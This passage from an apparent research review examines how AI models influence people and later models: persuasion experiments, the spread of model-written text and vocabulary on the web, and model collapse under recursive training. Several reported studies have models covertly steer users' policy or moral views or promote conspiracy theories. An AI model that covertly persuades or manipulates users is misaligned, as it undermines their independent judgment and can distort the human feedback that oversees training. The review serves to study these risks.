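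A passing remark also exposes people to much less text about the topic. The sentences that named basic income came to a median of 54 words in a covert conversation and 212 in an open one. That difference probably matters, given the results of a study of persuasion. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) pitted models against opponents including championship debaters and professional canvassers. The models were more persuasive because they supplied large amounts of information quickly. After coaching, the human experts could tie with a model that the researchers had limited to human speed and message length.

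People may also resist a chatbot less than a person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments on matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking with another person. Those who believed they were talking with an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, people described an AI's position as fixed, which would make arguing with it seem pointless.

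The field experiment is good evidence that covert persuasion on one policy has little effect, but weaker evidence about the effect of a general moral lean. Basic income came up in only 3.4 percent of the covert group's conversations, whereas a model that tends to reason from outcomes or stress personal ambition could do so whenever someone asks for advice. No experiment has yet measured the effect of such a lean over months of ordinary use, though researchers have looked for wider influence in chat logs. Stronger persuasion would also risk driving people away. Even with these restrained instructions, people in the covert group found the chatbot slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it than people who used the unmodified version.

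### Why some effects lasted longer than others

| Experiment | People | What the model did | Effect right afterwards | Effect later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues, first study | 124 | Argued from rules or from outcomes | d = 0.90 and 0.98 | d = 0.53 and 0.73 after two weeks |
| Teng and colleagues | 53, then 47 | Pushed ratings toward the middle | −0.50 and +1.25 points out of 9 | −0.67 and +1.48 after two weeks |
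| Rahman and colleagues | 200 | Helped people think, with no set direction | d = 0.37 to 0.51 | Near zero by the next task |
| Velez and colleagues, open conversation | 1,406 | Argued openly against the person's view | 0.36 standard deviations | Not measured |
| Velez and colleagues, pilot | 2,922 | Praised social media | 0.17 standard deviations | 0.10 after three weeks, 0.03 after nine |

Across these experiments, effects lasted when the researchers had told the model to push in some direction and faded when they had not. The pilot in the last row gives the clearest evidence that the instruction matters. Before their main experiment, Velez and colleagues spent about a week testing two versions of their chatbot on people paid to discuss social media and mental health. One version argued that social media is good for mental health, and the other gave a balanced account. Since everyone discussed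 the same topic on the same service, the slant of the answers explains the difference between the groups. That difference shrank by about 40 percent after three weeks and was not distinguishable from zero after nine. However, the pilot concerned opinions about social media rather than moral judgments, and the researchers had not registered its analysis in advance.

*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations with a model told to weaken people's political views reduced their confidence in those views for up to 21 days. When researchers told the model to strengthen the views instead, it had no such effect. Models may therefore be better at lowering people's confidence in their views than at raising it.

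Longer exposure didn't reliably produce stronger or more lasting effects. Teng and colleagues spent five minutes on each scenario, less than many of Rahman and colleagues' participants spent with their model, but found the more durable change. Over eight weeks of covert remarks, weekly surveys showed no sign of a growing effect. Repetition may instead change how people see the model. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with a model on five consecutive days. Repeated contact changed how competent, useful and close to them people found the model more than personalized answers did. The study didn't measure moral values, but people who come to trust a model in this way might take its moral advice more seriously.

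The choice of measure probably explains much of the contrast. Both experiments that found moral judgments still shifted after two weeks asked people about the same dilemmas or scenarios they had discussed. Someone who remembers the chatbot's argument about the teacher and the ruler, or the revised rating, can easily give the same answer again. Rahman and colleagues used a general questionnaire that never mentioned the dilemmas. They changed its questions each time and gave people a new dilemma before the final measurement. This was a harder test, because an effect would show up only if it reached people's broader priorities.

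Changes in general priorities can last for weeks, though. Rahman and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a 30-minute exercise designed to change particular values still had a detectable effect four weeks later. So the questionnaire alone can't explain why their own effect vanished within minutes. It probably vanished in part because they didn't deliberately try to change participants' values.

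The small samples add uncertainty in both directions. When only a few dozen people take part, an effect usually has to look large to reach statistical significance, so the figures from Hong Kong may well be too high. With 50 people in each group, Rahman and colleagues could easily have missed a lasting shift as small as the one in the social-media pilot, though their result does rule out the persistence of anything like the full effect. Velez and colleagues, who ran the only open conversation with a large sample, had planned a second survey four weeks later but dropped it because the covert effect was so small. As a result, nobody knows how much of the 21-point shift lasted.

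A better experiment would have a directive and a neutral model discuss the same moral dilemmas with several thousand people, then test those people on new dilemmas weeks later. Until someone runs one, the safest reading is that a deliberate attempt to influence people can change specific judgments for at least two weeks, while a neutral conversation measurably affects general values for only a few minutes.

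### What influenced people would bring to ratings

A chatbot can have a large effect on individuals without shifting the average of the ratings that a developer collects. Velez and colleagues' chatbot argued against basic income with its supporters and for it with its opponents, so many of the shifts would cancel out in an average. Teng and colleagues' chatbot likewise pulled strict and lenient people toward each other. Raters influenced in this way would disagree less, but their average judgment might hardly move. The rule-based chatbot and the three commercial models, by contrast, pushed nearly everyone the same way. A widely used model with a consistent lean would have an effect more like theirs, which could shift the average rating.

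In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans talked with a model about conspiracy theories they were unsure of. The models raised belief in a theory when told to argue for it and lowered belief when told to argue against it, but later corrections reversed the increase. Requiring the model to give only accurate information made it much worse at promoting the theories.

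Moral questions offer fewer facts for making such corrections, but people don't accept moral advice blindly. Akbulut and colleagues mention an experiment in which people were less likely to adopt an AI's moral advice when it came with bad reasons. Some of the influence in these experiments may therefore come from good arguments. Whether being persuaded by a good argument counts as distortion is a separate philosophical question.

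The timing of a conversation would matter too. A rater who discusses one comparison with a neutral model might keep a slight lean for the next few minutes of work, while a rater who argued with a directive model last week might keep specific verdicts for longer. As an extreme case, suppose raters would normally split evenly between two answers, but all of them have just had an open conversation that moves opinion 21 points toward answer A. They would then prefer A 71 percent of the time. Under the formulas for approval training with a β of 0.5, a model that began by giving both answers equally often would end up giving A 86 percent of the time. If the conversations moved raters by only 1 point, the model would give A 52 percent of the time.

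These figures are based on the untested assumption that opinions about a policy carry over fully into choices between answers. The experiments show that models can influence people's judgments, but none included training a model on the judgments of the people it had influenced, so they don't show whether later models learn from the change.

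## Model-written text and vocabulary on the public web

Developers pretrain models largely on text from the public web, where people now publish a great deal of model-written text, so a model can influence its successors even without influencing raters. Estimates of the amount vary widely because detection software makes mistakes and the answer depends on which pages one counts.

### How much of the web comes from models

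Common Crawl, a nonprofit, archives a snapshot of the public web roughly once a month, and developers pretrain many models on filtered versions of its archive. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots from January 2019 to August 2026. They estimate that about 24 percent of the pages in the last snapshot contained text that a model had written or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

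Model-written text is more common on obscure sites. Visokay and colleagues ranked sites by PageRank, which scores a site highly when many well-linked sites link to it. The top tier holds a few hundred sites, such as WordPress.org and the Internet Archive, and 11.6 percent of its pages contained model-written or model-edited text. In the bottom tier, which includes small businesses and personal sites, 27.5 percent did. The two lowest tiers accounted for about four-fifths of the growth in such text since 2021. The share was also higher on pages only in English (32.8 percent) than on pages with no English (17 percent), and much higher on .com sites (29.5 percent) than on .edu and .gov sites (about 6 percent each).

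These figures describe the text available for training, and a particular training set may differ. A developer that favors well-linked sites would take in a smaller share of model-written text than the average, while one that trains mostly on English would take in a larger share.

### Correcting for detector error

Suppose a model wrote a share p of all pages, and a detector catches a share s of those and wrongly flags a share f of the rest. Then

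flagged share = p × s + (1 − p) × f

p = (flagged share − f) / (s − f)

If a detector flags 70 percent of model-written pages, 5 percent of human-written pages and 25 percent of pages overall, the true share of model-written pages is (0.25 − 0.05) / (0.70 − 0.05), or about 31 percent.

Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this correction, combining two detectors for English pages and letting the error rates vary by language, type of site and text length. To measure false positives, they ran the detectors on pages archived before 2022, when models had written almost nothing on the web. Their main detector, Open Pangram, flagged 4.5 percent of the old English-only pages and 28.5 percent of the old bilingual ones. They also ran a commercial detector on 20,100 of the old pages. It flagged only two, neither of which Open Pangram had flagged, so Open Pangram's flags were almost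 certainly mistakes.

Missed detections are harder to measure, because measuring them requires texts known to come from models. Visokay and colleagues used existing collections of such texts, and Open Pangram detected 66 to 100 percent of the English ones, depending on the collection. It detected only 36 percent of the non-English ones, which came from models of around 2023. Nobody knows how closely these collections resemble ordinary web pages. The published interval for the 24 percent estimate, 22.9 to 24.4 percent, looks narrow compared with the variation in these detection rates.

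Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) found a much lower figure in the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* They ran Open Pangram on 10,000 English pages that Common Crawl collected in July 2026, and it flagged 10 percent. Among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release, it flagged more than a third. The two numbers differ mainly because much of the web predates ChatGPT. However, only 10 to 15 percent of pages carry a date in their code, and Pew cautions that these pages are not a random subset. The higher figure therefore applies to dated pages, probably mostly news and blog posts, and not to everything published since 2022.

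Pew's 10 percent is far below the 32.8 percent that Visokay and colleagues report for English-only pages, probably mostly because of differences in what each group counted. Pew used a stricter cutoff, which flagged only about 1 percent of pages from before ChatGPT, so it would also have missed more pages that a model had lightly edited. Visokay and colleagues left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of text. Pew also did not correct for misses, but that seems to explain only a little of the gap. With 1 percent of human pages wrongly flagged and 72.5 percent of model-written pages caught, the formula raises Pew's figure to about 13 percent. The age of pages can't explain the gap, since both samples include old pages. Both methods show the share rising, but until someone reconciles them, the share for English pages could plausibly be anywhere from a tenth to a third.

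### Which kinds of variety fell

The share of web pages written by models may matter mainly if those pages are less varied than the ones people write. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) compared the two using monthly samples of newly archived English pages from August 2022 to May 2025. By the end of that period, a detector classified about 35 percent of new sites as AI-generated or AI-assisted.

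The researchers measured variety of meaning by converting each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and averaging the similarity between pairs. Pages flagged as AI were 33 percent more similar to one another than other pages were, although similarity was low in both groups (0.070 and 0.053 on a scale where 1 is identical). In months with more AI text, new pages were also more alike in meaning (a correlation of 0.47) and more positive in tone (0.56). Positive tone averaged 0.70 for flagged pages and 0.34 for the rest.

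Dolezal and colleagues found no significant change in variety of style, in factual accuracy or in how often pages linked to outside sources, although 83 percent of the Americans they surveyed agreed that individual writing styles were giving way to a uniform voice. But with only 33 monthly samples, a correlation has to reach about 0.34 to be statistically significant. The correlation for style was 0.24, in the direction of less variety, so a moderate decline remains possible.

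The positive findings are also uncertain, because AI text became more common throughout these years and would correlate with anything else that was changing steadily. The direct comparison between flagged and unflagged pages avoids this problem, but the study doesn't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the subject. A shop's product pages are cheerful and repetitive whoever writes them, and shops may use models more than other sites do.

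### How "delve" spread

Soon after ChatGPT's release, readers noticed that it overused certain words, most famously "delve". Because words are easy to count, researchers have traced this habit through much of the feedback loop.

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, examined whether approval training leads models to overuse certain words. They had two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 complete 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020. One version was only pretrained, and the other had further training that included preference comparisons. The further-trained version used "nuanced" about 51 times per million words, compared with 0.6 times for the pretrained one. It also made heavier use of 28 of the 32 words that other researchers had listed as typical of AI.

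This shows that the overuse arises after pretraining, but not that raters caused it, because the later training also included supervised fine-tuning and safety training. Juzek and Ward therefore imitated the rating task with 400 people, most of them in Africa, because companies often hire raters in poorer countries. Each person chose between two abstracts at a time, both written by Llama with the same content and length, but one containing more of the overused words. After the researchers excluded nearly half the participants, mostly for failing attention checks, the rest had chosen the abstract with more of those words 52.4 percent of the time.

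That preference is real but small. By the formulas for approval training, it corresponds to a score gap of about 0.1. Training with a β of 0.5 would multiply the odds of the word-heavy abstract over the other by only 1.2, and even a β of 0.1 would multiply them by only 2.6. By contrast, Llama's use of "nuanced" rose more than 80-fold, even though raters chose the abstracts containing it only 46.6 percent of the time. Juzek and Ward had also removed "delve" and other notorious words from the test. Their experiment makes it likely that raters contributed to the overuse in general, but it doesn't show that raters caused most of it or that they caused the overuse of "delve" in particular.

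The favored words then spread through written text. Bestvater and colleagues counted 27 such words and phrases on pages published after ChatGPT's release and found that they rose from 12 per 10,000 words in early 2023 to 26 in early 2026. These counts can't show whether people adopted the words, since a writer can paste in a model-written paragraph containing "delve" without ever using the word otherwise. *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that words such as "significant" also became more common in talks at machine-learning conferences, but speakers may read from notes that a model helped to write.

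Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) studied unscripted speech in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* to distinguish people adopting models' vocabulary from people pasting model-written text. They have since extended the study to podcasts published up to April 2026. From 1.4 million episodes, they kept about 825,000 that had at least two speakers taking turns and that a classifier labeled as spontaneous based on features such as hesitations and corrections.

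The researchers estimated how often people would have said each word that ChatGPT favors if ChatGPT had never been released. To do this, they combined the frequencies of words that ChatGPT does not favor, weighted to match the favored word's frequency before the release. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" appeared in 44 percent more science and technology podcast episodes than estimated (confidence interval 22 to 63 percent). The increase was about 30 percent in education and business podcasts, and sports podcasts showed no increase. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favored most, 28 became more frequent. The effect disappeared when the researchers repeated the analysis with invented release dates well before the real one.

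This is good evidence that ChatGPT changed how people speak, though speakers may have picked up words from articles or colleagues rather than directly from a chatbot. To test whether chatbots can directly influence speech, Yakura and colleagues had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, participants described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58 percent of the time and the alternative 23 percent. The researchers assigned the synonyms at random, so the chatbot must have caused the difference. Only 15 people noticed anything odd about its vocabulary.

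The pattern extends beyond English, at least in writing. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, had GPT-4.1-mini complete news sentences from their first halves. The study then compared the model's endings with the real ones to find the 20 content words it overused most in each language. Verbs meaning "emphasize" or "highlight" were among the most overused words in 24 of the 34 languages. Between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, the top 20 words became 15.1 percent more frequent in news text on average, while comparison words that the model did not overuse became 4.5 percent less frequent. The top 20 words became more frequent in 26 languages and less frequent in eight, including Japanese and Persian.

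Juzek calls these findings correlational. The mix of news sources changed between the two periods in ways the data don't record, and many of the words were already becoming slightly more common before ChatGPT. It is also impossible to tell from the study whether a journalist picked up a verb that models use often or had a model write the sentence. This difference hardly matters for training data, because the verb ends up in the text either way, but it does matter for whether people can still supply independent input.

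### Whether the loop closed

Yakura and colleagues found a modest rise in people's use of the few dozen words that ChatGPT favored most. Across all 3,535 words they examined, the average change was less than a seventh as large. Most of what people say was therefore unaffected, so the conclusion that human language can no longer serve as an independent anchor for training goes further than their evidence.

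The later history of "delve" is also evidence against a self-reinforcing loop. Its use in podcasts peaked around mid-2024, then fell to 15 percent below the level expected without ChatGPT in science and technology, and 35 percent below it in a sample across all subjects. By then the word was widely known as a sign of AI writing, and Yakura and colleagues suspect that speakers began to avoid it. GPT-5 also showed a much weaker preference for "delve" than its predecessors, which the researchers attribute to OpenAI reacting. Bestvater and colleagues' counts fit this account. On pages published after ChatGPT's release, the frequency of AI-typical words has barely changed since early 2024, although the share of .com pages that their detector flags has more than doubled.

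So no one has yet shown that later models overuse "delve" because earlier models put it on the web, which would be the last step of the loop. People or developers seem to have reversed the trend for that word. But the less notorious words "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" remained more common in podcasts, perhaps because fewer people recognized them as signs of AI.

The researchers disagree somewhat about where this leads. In *Role Reversals*, published in Communications of the ACM, Yakura warns that people's language could become less diverse, while Levin Brinkmann, who co-wrote the podcast study, expects people and AI to evolve together.

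### Writing help and the narrowing of variety

Many people ask a model to help with their own text rather than write one from scratch. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had 100 people write an essay on whether money leads to happiness and randomly gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o-mini. About half of these 55 used it heavily. The heavy users were 68.9 percent more likely than people without access to write an essay that took no side. They also found their essays less creative and less in their own voice, but were about as satisfied with them.

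The experiment randomized access to the model, but participants with access chose how much to rely on it. People without a firm opinion may have been more inclined to let the model write, in which case their essays would have been more neutral even without it. Those who used the model only for information or advice wrote essays much like the unaided ones.

A second test avoids this problem by comparing revisions of the same drafts. Abdulhai and colleagues took 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars, each with an expert's comments and the student's own revision, and had three commercial models revise the same drafts using the same comments. The students' revisions changed the meaning slightly and in many different directions, while the models' revisions changed it more and mostly toward support for self-driving cars. This happened to some extent even when the models were told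 to correct only the grammar. In one such edit, a student's remark that "perhaps America is not ready" for the cars became a statement that the country is not ready until it can introduce them efficiently.

In an experiment by Doshi and Hauser, people who received story ideas from a model wrote better stories, but the stories were more alike. Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026), who describe this experiment in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, looked for the same loss of variety in the 14,262 papers published since 1982 at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction, and did not find it. Vocabulary became more varied, and the use of AI-typical words peaked around 2024 and then declined. Papers began to share more phrases in 2021, before ChatGPT, but by 2026 this measure had returned to its historical level. Researchers writing for expert reviewers presumably revise a model's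 suggestions more than most people do, so the result may not apply to the web at large, but it does show that widespread use of models need not make writing more uniform.

### From words to values

Vocabulary is an imperfect guide to how values might spread. People have reasons for their moral views but no reason to defend "cup" against "mug", so they can adopt a chatbot's word without giving anything up. The conversations with neutral models described earlier changed people's general values for only a few minutes. The picture-guessing game doesn't show that any one person keeps using an adopted word for longer than that, since people were tested after three minutes. The podcasts show a change in vocabulary that lasted for months across a population, but repeated exposure and imitation among speakers could have sustained it.

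Other evidence concerns values more directly. In an experiment described by Kosch and colleagues, Jakesch and colleagues gave 1,506 people a writing assistant that favored one side of a debate. The assistant changed what people wrote and what they later said they believed. Abdulhai and colleagues compared reviews of about 9,000 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, each of which had one review by a person and one that a detector attributed to a model. The reviews attributed to a model gave scores a full point higher on average and focused less on whether the work was clear or significant. The two sets of reviews thus applied different standards for good research, and such differences affect which papers a conference accepts.

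A model's leanings can also reach later models without anyone changing their mind. If a person with firm opinions posts a neutral essay that a chatbot wrote, the next crawl collects it. Bhatia and colleagues' experiments suggest that training on such essays could make a later model more neutral, since their models became more neutral about immigration after fine-tuning on conversations with an earlier chatbot. No one has yet traced a stance from published model-written essays into a newly pretrained model, whose training data would mix such essays with much more human writing.

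If a stance spread this way, people might not correct it as they seem to have corrected "delve". Anyone can spot an odd word in a single paragraph, but a shift toward neutral conclusions or a cheerful tone shows only when someone compares thousands of texts, each of which may look reasonable by itself.

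## Repeated training on model-generated data

A model-written essay that enters one training set can influence the next model, whose own essays may enter a later training set. Slight changes at each step could add up over many generations. Most research on such chains has focused on model collapse, in which models trained over generations on model output degrade in quality, starting with the loss of rare cases. Cognitive scientists had earlier studied where a chain of learners ends up, and their findings are more directly relevant to values.

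### A bell curve fitted to its own samples

In the simplest chain, each model is a bell curve rather than a neural network. The original data are n samples from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of 1. The first model is the bell curve with the same mean and variance as those samples. Each later model is fitted in the same way to n new samples from the previous model, and the old samples are discarded.

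The standard way of fitting, called maximum likelihood, averages the squared distances of the samples from their own mean. This average tends to come out too low, because the samples lie closer to their own mean than to the true one. The size of the shortfall is known exactly:

expected variance after a round = (n − 1) / n × variance before the round

With n = 10, the expected variance falls to 0.9 after one round, 0.81 after two and 0.35 after ten. With n = 1,000, it is still 0.99 after ten rounds.

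Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes this bias and keeps the expected variance at 1, but Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) show in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* that the variance in any given run still falls to zero. It falls because each round multiplies the variance by a random factor. If the factor were 1.5 or 0.5 with equal probability, it would average 1, but a run that got one of each would keep only 0.75 of its variance. A few runs with very large variances keep the average at 1 while nearly all the others shrink. With n = 10, a typical run has about a tenth of its original variance left after 20 rounds.

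Rare cases disappear first. By the time the variance has fallen to 0.64, the share of samples more than 3 units from the center has dropped from 0.27 to 0.018 percent, a factor of 15, while the share within 1 unit has risen from 68 to 79 percent.

If a word occurs once in a large body of text, a new sample of the same size has a 37 percent chance of missing it, and after that the word cannot return. By Suresh and colleagues' formula, the chance of surviving ten rounds is about 16 percent for a word that occurs once, 82 percent for one that occurs ten times, and nearly 100 percent for one that occurs a hundred times.

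The same mathematics applies to opinions. Suppose 80 percent of the texts take one side of a moral question and the rest take the other. If each generation of models learns only from the last, one side eventually disappears, and there is an 80 percent chance that the majority view is the one that remains. The expected share of the majority view stays at 80 percent throughout, so the initial lean does not grow on average. Chance alone can therefore produce homogenization and lock-in without a self-reinforcing loop.

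### The experiment in Nature

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) brought the problem to wide attention. The researchers fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. For each block of 64 tokens in the articles, they had the model write the next 64 tokens. This gave them a synthetic dataset as large as the original, on which they trained the next generation. They continued to generation 9 and ran each experiment five times.

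The researchers scored each generation of models by its perplexity on real articles. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among at each step, so lower is better. Perplexity worsened from 20 to 28 when they kept none of the original data, but only slightly when they mixed a random 10 percent of it into each generation's training. The second group of models also made ten passes through the data instead of five, so the retained articles may not explain the whole difference. Elsewhere, the paper gives a perplexity of 34 rather than 20 for the model trained on real articles, which makes the size of the decline in performance less certain than its direction.

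The decline was visible in the text. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with a muddled account of revival architecture, while generation 9 produced a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. Over the generations, the output lost variety, as more of it consisted of sequences that the first model would have given a high probability. It also accumulated errors, in the form of sequences that the first model would never have produced.

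Shumailov and colleagues generated the text with beam search, which looks for high-probability continuations. Rare phrasing probably disappeared faster than it would have with ordinary random sampling.

### Adding to old data instead of replacing it

Text already on the internet remains available after a model is trained. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares two ways of training successive models. In one, each generation's output replaces the old data, and in the other, it is added to the old data.

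The difference is easiest to work out for linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of d inputs. The first model learns from T real data points whose outputs contain random noise with variance σ². It then produces T new outputs, with fresh noise, for the next model to learn from. The expected error after n rounds is

replacing: σ²d / (T − d − 1) × n

adding: σ²d / (T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

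Gerstgrasser and colleagues took the first formula from earlier work and derived the second. The sum in the second never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, however many rounds follow. When data accumulate, the output from round i makes up only 1/i of the data at that point, so its noise contributes only 1/i² as much to the squared error. They also considered a chain that discards old data but generates a larger synthetic dataset each round, to match the size of the growing collection. Its error grows slowly but without limit.

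| Rounds | Error when replacing data | Error when replacing with ever larger datasets | Error when adding data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.6 |

The table gives each error as a multiple of the first model's.

Experiments with language models showed the same pattern. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained small models from scratch on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. When they replaced the original stories with model-generated ones, the smallest model's loss rose from 1.82 (a perplexity of about 6) to 2.39 by the fourth generation and 2.91 (about 18) by the tenth. When they added the generated stories to the originals instead, its loss fell slightly, to 1.74 by the fourth generation. Larger synthetic datasets without the original stories gave a loss of 2.18, so the benefit did not come only from having more data.

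The results for images were less reassuring. Models trained on photographs of faces still worsened slowly even when the researchers kept the old data and added to it, and the faces they generated lost rarer details such as glasses. Keeping the old data can limit the average error without preserving rare features.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so the experiment shows that a fixed body of text can keep later models close to it, whoever wrote it. A developer that always includes text from before ChatGPT would similarly keep its models close to the values people expressed then. That text is independent of the models, but it preserves any moral mistakes it contains and can't reflect later changes in people's views.

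Adding fresh human data would help more. In *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, Turgeman and Tirer (2026) again fit a bell curve, but they add a mixture of real and generated samples in each round without labeling which is which. They prove that any fixed share of real data, however small, eventually brings the fitted curve back to the true one. If less than half of each new batch is synthetic, the estimated mean improves about as fast as it would with only real data. Above half, it improves more slowly, and at 90 percent their setup implies that halving the squared error requires multiplying the total number of rounds by about 32.

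Detectors flag about a third of recently published web pages as AI-generated, which is below that threshold, though a language model is far more complicated than a bell curve. The theorem also assumes that real data always come from an unchanging source, which is a bigger problem for values. If conversations with models have shifted what people believe, new human text passes on part of that shift, so it is not independent of the models even though people wrote it.

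Developers also train models on the output of one another's models. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, represent these relationships as a network and show that collapse depends on whether information from a stable source, such as human data, can reach every model in it. In one of their examples, a model with access to a stable source still collapses because it also learns from a model that trains only on its own output. They also count an old model that nobody updates as a stable source, so a stable source isn't necessarily independent of models.

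### The dispute over what counts as collapse

Researchers sometimes disagree about whether a model has collapsed because they define collapse differently. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, examined 28 papers and found eight definitions. One counts any increase in error caused by synthetic data as collapse, and another requires the error to grow without limit. Others concern the loss of variety, the disappearance of rare data or the appearance of content unlike anything in the real data.

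These differences can reverse a conclusion. In one experiment with an image generator, the error doubled by the fifth generation and then leveled off. The researchers who ran it reported collapse, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues concluded from the same graph that adding data had prevented collapse, because the error had stopped growing.

Schaeffer and colleagues expect that models trained on a growing mixture of real and synthetic data will not decline catastrophically but will lose some rare data, though they can't say how much. They calculate that, in the simplest word-counting model, the time until only one outcome remains is proportional to the amount of data times its variety. At the scale of the public web, developers could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse. Rare views could still be lost early, since a word that occurs only once may disappear in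 the first round. Schaeffer also co-wrote the paper on adding data, so the two papers are not independent.

Accounts from 2026 still differ in emphasis. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, describe collapse as inevitable when models train only on synthetic data, and warn that even a small proportion of such data can cause it. Turgeman and Tirer start from the observation that generative models "continue to improve dramatically". These accounts can both be right because definitions of collapse vary.

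No published study appears to have found collapse in a deployed language model. The rapid progress since the Nature paper is strong evidence against a general decline in quality. It is weaker evidence against the loss of rare knowledge or minority views, because overall scores can rise while these disappear. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found an uneven effect in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. After fine-tuning on accumulated synthetic data, the model got better at some kinds of grade-school mathematics it had already handled well, such as problems about money, and worse at some it had struggled with, such as algebra. If values behave similarly, a model could become better at explaining common moral views and worse at explaining unusual ones, and an average score might not reveal the change.

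### Where a chain of learners ends up

In the simple cases of model collapse above, variety disappears, but which view survives depends on chance. Iterated learning, in which each learner learns from the last and teaches the next, can instead have a predictable outcome. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) analyzes this process for Bayesian learners. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, meaning a probability for each hypothesis before seeing any evidence, and updates it by the rules of probability.

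Griffiths and Kalish proved that the probability that a learner in the chain holds a given hypothesis converges to that hypothesis's prior probability, whatever the first learner was taught. *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (2016) illustrates this with learners who are biased toward English but whose first teacher speaks Quenya, one of Tolkien's invented languages. After enough generations, the learners teach one another English.

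A small example shows how this could work for values. Suppose there are two moral outlooks, A and B, and every learner gives A a prior probability of 0.7. People with outlook A approve of white lies 80 percent of the time, and people with outlook B 20 percent of the time. Each learner hears a single verdict from the previous learner. By Bayes' rule, the probability of A rises to 0.90 after an approval and falls to 0.37 after a disapproval. The learner then adopts an outlook at random according to these probabilities and passes its own verdict to the next learner.

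If the first teacher holds B, the first learner adopts A with probability 0.48, the second with probability 0.63 and the third with probability 0.68, and the probability then settles at 0.70. If the first teacher holds A, the probabilities are 0.80, 0.73 and 0.71, and they settle at the same value. The chain stays there because the verdicts then occur exactly as often as each learner's prior predicts, so on average they don't change the probability that the next learner adopts A. Giving each learner more evidence would slow the convergence but not change the final value.

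The first teacher's outlook has no lasting influence, so the chain's final values fail to track it. This result depends on several conditions:

- All the learners have the same prior, and they interpret the evidence correctly.
- Each learner chooses a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its probability.
- Each learner's only evidence comes from the previous learner.

Changing the second condition can greatly change the outcome. If learners always adopt the more probable outlook, the chain in the example settles at 50 percent A, so the prior no longer affects the result. But if the verdicts are less informative, with approval rates of 65 and 35 percent, a modest bias toward A in the prior is enough to make every learner adopt A, whatever verdict it receives, and B disappears in the first step.

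Relaxing the third condition gives people outside the chain some influence, though only a little if learners rarely learn from them. In the original example, if each learner has a 10 percent chance of learning from a person who holds B instead of from its predecessor, the long-run share of A falls from 70 to 67 percent. With a 50 percent chance, it falls to 57 percent.

Experiments with people support the theorem. In *Iterated Learning* (2007), each participant learned how one quantity depended on another, and the next participant learned from their answers. Within one to four generations, the answers converged on a rising straight line, whatever relationship the first participant had been taught.

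### Language models as the learners

Ren and colleagues extended the theorem to language models in 2024. They studied in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. As Guo, Wu and Yiu explain in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026), Ren and colleagues proved that if in-context learning approximates Bayesian inference, repeated learning from a model's own output increasingly amplifies the biases in its prior. *Shaping Shared Languages* (2025) describes their finding as the gradual amplification of subtle biases.

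In the theorem, the chain moves toward the prior and stops there, so amplification does not continue forever. A lean in the starting data grows if it is weaker than the prior's and shrinks if it is stronger. Real models may depart from the theorem. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024), which uses such chains to measure models' assumptions, warns that neural networks are far from ideal Bayesian learners.

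Guo and colleagues tested related predictions by fine-tuning instead of prompting. For ten generations, they trained LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B on 50,000 passages written by the previous generation. Each generation started from the same pretrained model, which kept the equivalent of the prior fixed. They measured how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures.

When the chain began with ordinary text, this score rose to 0.47 by the third generation and fell to 0.31 by the tenth. When it began with artificial text of extremely regular structure, the score went from 0.52 to 0.54 and then to 0.33. The two chains ended close together, as the theorem would suggest, although ten generations are too few to tell whether they had reached a final state.

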